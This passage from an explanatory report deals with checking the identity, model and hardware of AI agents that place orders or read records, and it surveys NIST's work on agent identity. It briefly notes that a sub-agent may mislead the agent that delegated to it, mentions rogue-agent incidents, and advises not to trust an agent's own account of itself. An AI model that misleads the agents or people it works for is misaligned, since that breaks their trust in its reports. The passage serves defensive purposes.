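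**An unattested sub-agent** is the hardest fault to notice. Suppose the purchasing agent leaves the price negotiation to a sub-agent on another server. If the sub-agent writes to the supplier directly, its messages lack a valid receipt. If it reports only to the purchasing agent, its text becomes part of a request that the supplier never sees, and the final order still has a valid receipt. The simulation by Nguyen and Husain has the same gap, because it checks only the first agent that a request reaches.

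Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegation, in which each agent should pass on no more authority than it received. The supplier can partly work around this by treating anything the sub-agent agreed to as a draft. It sends the full terms to the purchasing agent and accepts only an order that repeats the quantity, price and delivery date and is covered by the purchasing agent's own receipt. The sub-agent may still have misled the purchasing agent, but the supplier knows which terms the attested model put in the order.

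### Letting a service do the checking

Few motor suppliers will want to write software that reads reports from AMD and NVIDIA. They can use a verification service instead, or run an existing program such as Veraison, an open-source verifier that Sokolov recommends.

The draft standard by Voit and colleagues would let the supplier read the results from any such service in the same way. The service gives a whole-number rating to up to eight aspects of a machine, such as its hardware, its configuration, the software in its memory and whether outsiders can read that memory. It uses standard codes from 2 to 31 to affirm an aspect, 32 to 95 to give a warning, and 96 to 127 to mark the machine as untrustworthy in that respect ("contraindicated"). The service makes no judgment when it gives 0, 1 or −1. Other negative numbers are for codes outside the standard.

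| What the service finds | Aspect | Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cryptographic check of the evidence fails | Any | 99 | Contraindicated |
| A machine it should recognise but doesn't | Instance identity | 97 | Contraindicated |
| Unrecognised software or files in memory | Executables | 33 | Warning |
| Genuine hardware or firmware with known flaws | Hardware | 32 | Warning |
| Data from an unattested source, such as a sub-agent | Sourced data | 32 | Warning |
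| A GPU report it can't interpret | Hardware | 1 | None |

If several codes apply to one aspect, the service must choose one from the most serious group. A supplier whose software doesn't recognize a particular code can still act on the range that code falls in.

Even so, the supplier shouldn't simply copy these verdicts into its policy. Unrecognised software gets only a warning, as a known firmware flaw does, but an unknown server program could sign receipts for any model. For the motor order, code 33 should therefore normally lead to a refusal.

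The eight aspects don't cover staleness, so Sokolov adds a verdict of "expired" to "attested" and "contested". Sokolov also keeps a separate verdict on whether anyone authorised the action, because the manufacturer's buyer may have properly approved an order that then ran on the wrong machine. The eight aspects also leave out certifications, so a service that checked the whole record would have to report on those in another format.

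The supplier doesn't have to contact the service for every order. In a combined method from Voit and colleagues, the service checks the agent's server at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and gives it a signed verdict. When the supplier sends a nonce, the server's hardware-protected environment signs the nonce together with the verdict. If the verdict dates from 9:00 and the order from 9:30, the supplier knows that the machine answering is the one the service checked half an hour earlier. The supplier doesn't need to see the full evidence, and the service doesn't learn who is dealing with the agent.

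The supplier now has to trust the service's honesty and competence. The draft leaves it to the service to publish which kinds of checks it makes, and doesn't require proof of how it reached a verdict. A single wrong reference value could make the service approve a bad program for all its customers. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the chip maker and the verifier rather than removing the need for it. A cautious supplier could ask the deployer to keep the raw reports so that another service can examine them in a dispute, and could use two services for its largest orders.

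Companies already sell related checks. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, whose "Know Your Agent" product adapts the identity checks that banks make on customers, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. They found that such products use incompatible credential formats. The draft codes would help with the machine's part of the record, but they may still change, and version 10 was set to expire on November 19, 2026.

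### More proof for higher stakes

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much the supplier could lose. Suppose one in 500 orders from unknown agents goes wrong and the supplier loses the full amount. The expected loss is then 80 euros on the motors and 4 cents on a 20-euro box of screws. Having an employee spend half an hour reading a custody statement might cost 20 euros, which makes sense for the motors but not for the screws.

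A clinic deciding whether to let an agent read medical records can't do the same sum. It can't take back a leaked diagnosis, and the patient bears most of the harm. A reasonable scale might look like this:

| | Reading a public page | 40,000 euro order | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Optional | Required | Required, with the organisation responsible |
| Hardware report | No | New one just before acceptance | New one for every session |
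| Model | No | Attested weights digest, or a name signed by whoever runs the model | Attested weights digest on the clinic's approved list |
| Custody signature | No | Yes, or payment in advance | Yes |
| Location | No | Operator's statement | Operator's statement and a signed timing test |
| Certification | No | Current, from an assessor the supplier's insurer accepts | Current, and covering health data |
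| If evidence is missing | Allow fewer requests per minute | Call the buyer or ask for payment first | Refuse, and have a person handle the request |

Hardly any agent could meet the requirements in the last column today, because nobody yet offers suppliers or clinics a signed timing test. Until someone does, a clinic would have to accept the operator's word about the country or keep agents out.

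Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute for evidence. *Back to the Future*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. It compares this to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends login prompts until the victim approves one. A clinic would do better to have a doctor approve one clearly limited request than 40 small ones.

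### Who should be able to demand a record

A deployer has little reason to produce this evidence if nobody asks for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require certain services, such as banks handling large transactions by AI systems, to demand IDs. Platforms could require IDs to use the connections they provide for agents. But anyone can write another connection that doesn't ask for an ID, so a platform might have to restrict access to the service itself.

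Large companies could also refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. HTTPS became normal on the web in a similar way, without central enforcement, after browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. A single supplier that demands a record may lose the order to a competitor, but a large platform or a law can change what every deployer does.

The strongest objection concerns people who run open models on their own machines. They have no deployer to issue an ID, and Chan and colleagues warn that requiring one could lock them out of services or force them to use a deployer. Requiring the full set of checks for the motor order would be worse for them than requiring a plain ID. Home computers rarely have processors and GPUs that can attest to a model, and the custody check is meant to rule out machines that the agent's operator can open, which includes theirs. Someone could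 therefore run the right model in good faith and be unable to prove it.

Small companies face a milder form of the problem. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out that compliance costs fall harder on them. Chan and colleagues also worry that IDs containing information about users could lead to unfair refusals. If a shop blocked all agents from cheap hosts because fraud is more common among them, most of the people it turned away would be honest customers with less money.

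Chan and colleagues propose that services admit agents without an ID but limit what they can do. For example, a messaging service could allow 1,000 messages a minute with an ID and 10 without. The limit would hardly affect a hobbyist's agent, but a spammer with 100,000 messages to send would need a week instead of an hour and 40 minutes. The spammer could open many connections at once, so the service would also have to limit new accounts or network addresses.

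They also suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites automatically. In one method, it gives the website's software a random value, checks that the value appears at an agreed address on the site, and then issues the certificate. A similar service for agents could work with common software for running models, so that users could get an ID without technical knowledge. NIST similarly argues that people will keep sharing their passwords with consumer agents unless the secure option is the easy one.

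A free certificate, like a key that an agent makes for itself, could show a supplier that the same key had been used before, but not which model or machine was behind it. A spammer could also collect 10,000 free IDs as easily as a hobbyist could get one, so a new ID should carry few privileges at first.

There is a good case for demanding proof for particular actions when people have another way to get the same thing. Someone who runs an agent at home can still buy the motors by paying in advance, which protects the supplier better than any attestation. A patient can log in and download a medical record without an agent. Requiring full records for reading web pages would exclude many people and prevent little harm. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs and admit that it remains unclear what information would justify turning an agent away.

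### What NIST asks for

In February 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, with research on their security and identity as one of its three priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for views on how to identify agents, including which information about an agent is essential, and proposed a demonstration project for companies' own use of agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, like the one the motor supplier is dealing with, though later stages may be.

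On October 27, NIST followed up with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, humans should be involved when the stakes are higher, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that organisations should apply the principles according to the risk of each transaction.

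In that account, the principles concern who an agent acts for and what it may do. A deployer could apparently follow all ten without ever telling a supplier which model or chips it uses. The principles would still help establish whether the manufacturer allowed its agent to spend 40,000 euros, which the hardware evidence can't show.

NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, and then a practice guide with worked examples. For now, it is taking comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is the US administration's new term for AI.)

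There is less guidance for organisations that deal with other people's agents. In mid-October NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that about half of the recent incidents at AI companies affected outsiders, whom the document doesn't address. The executive advises outsiders not to treat an agent's account of itself as evidence, and to keep their own logs where no agent can reach them. For the motor supplier, that means saving the order, the record, both nonces, the revocation list and the result of every check before the truck leaves.
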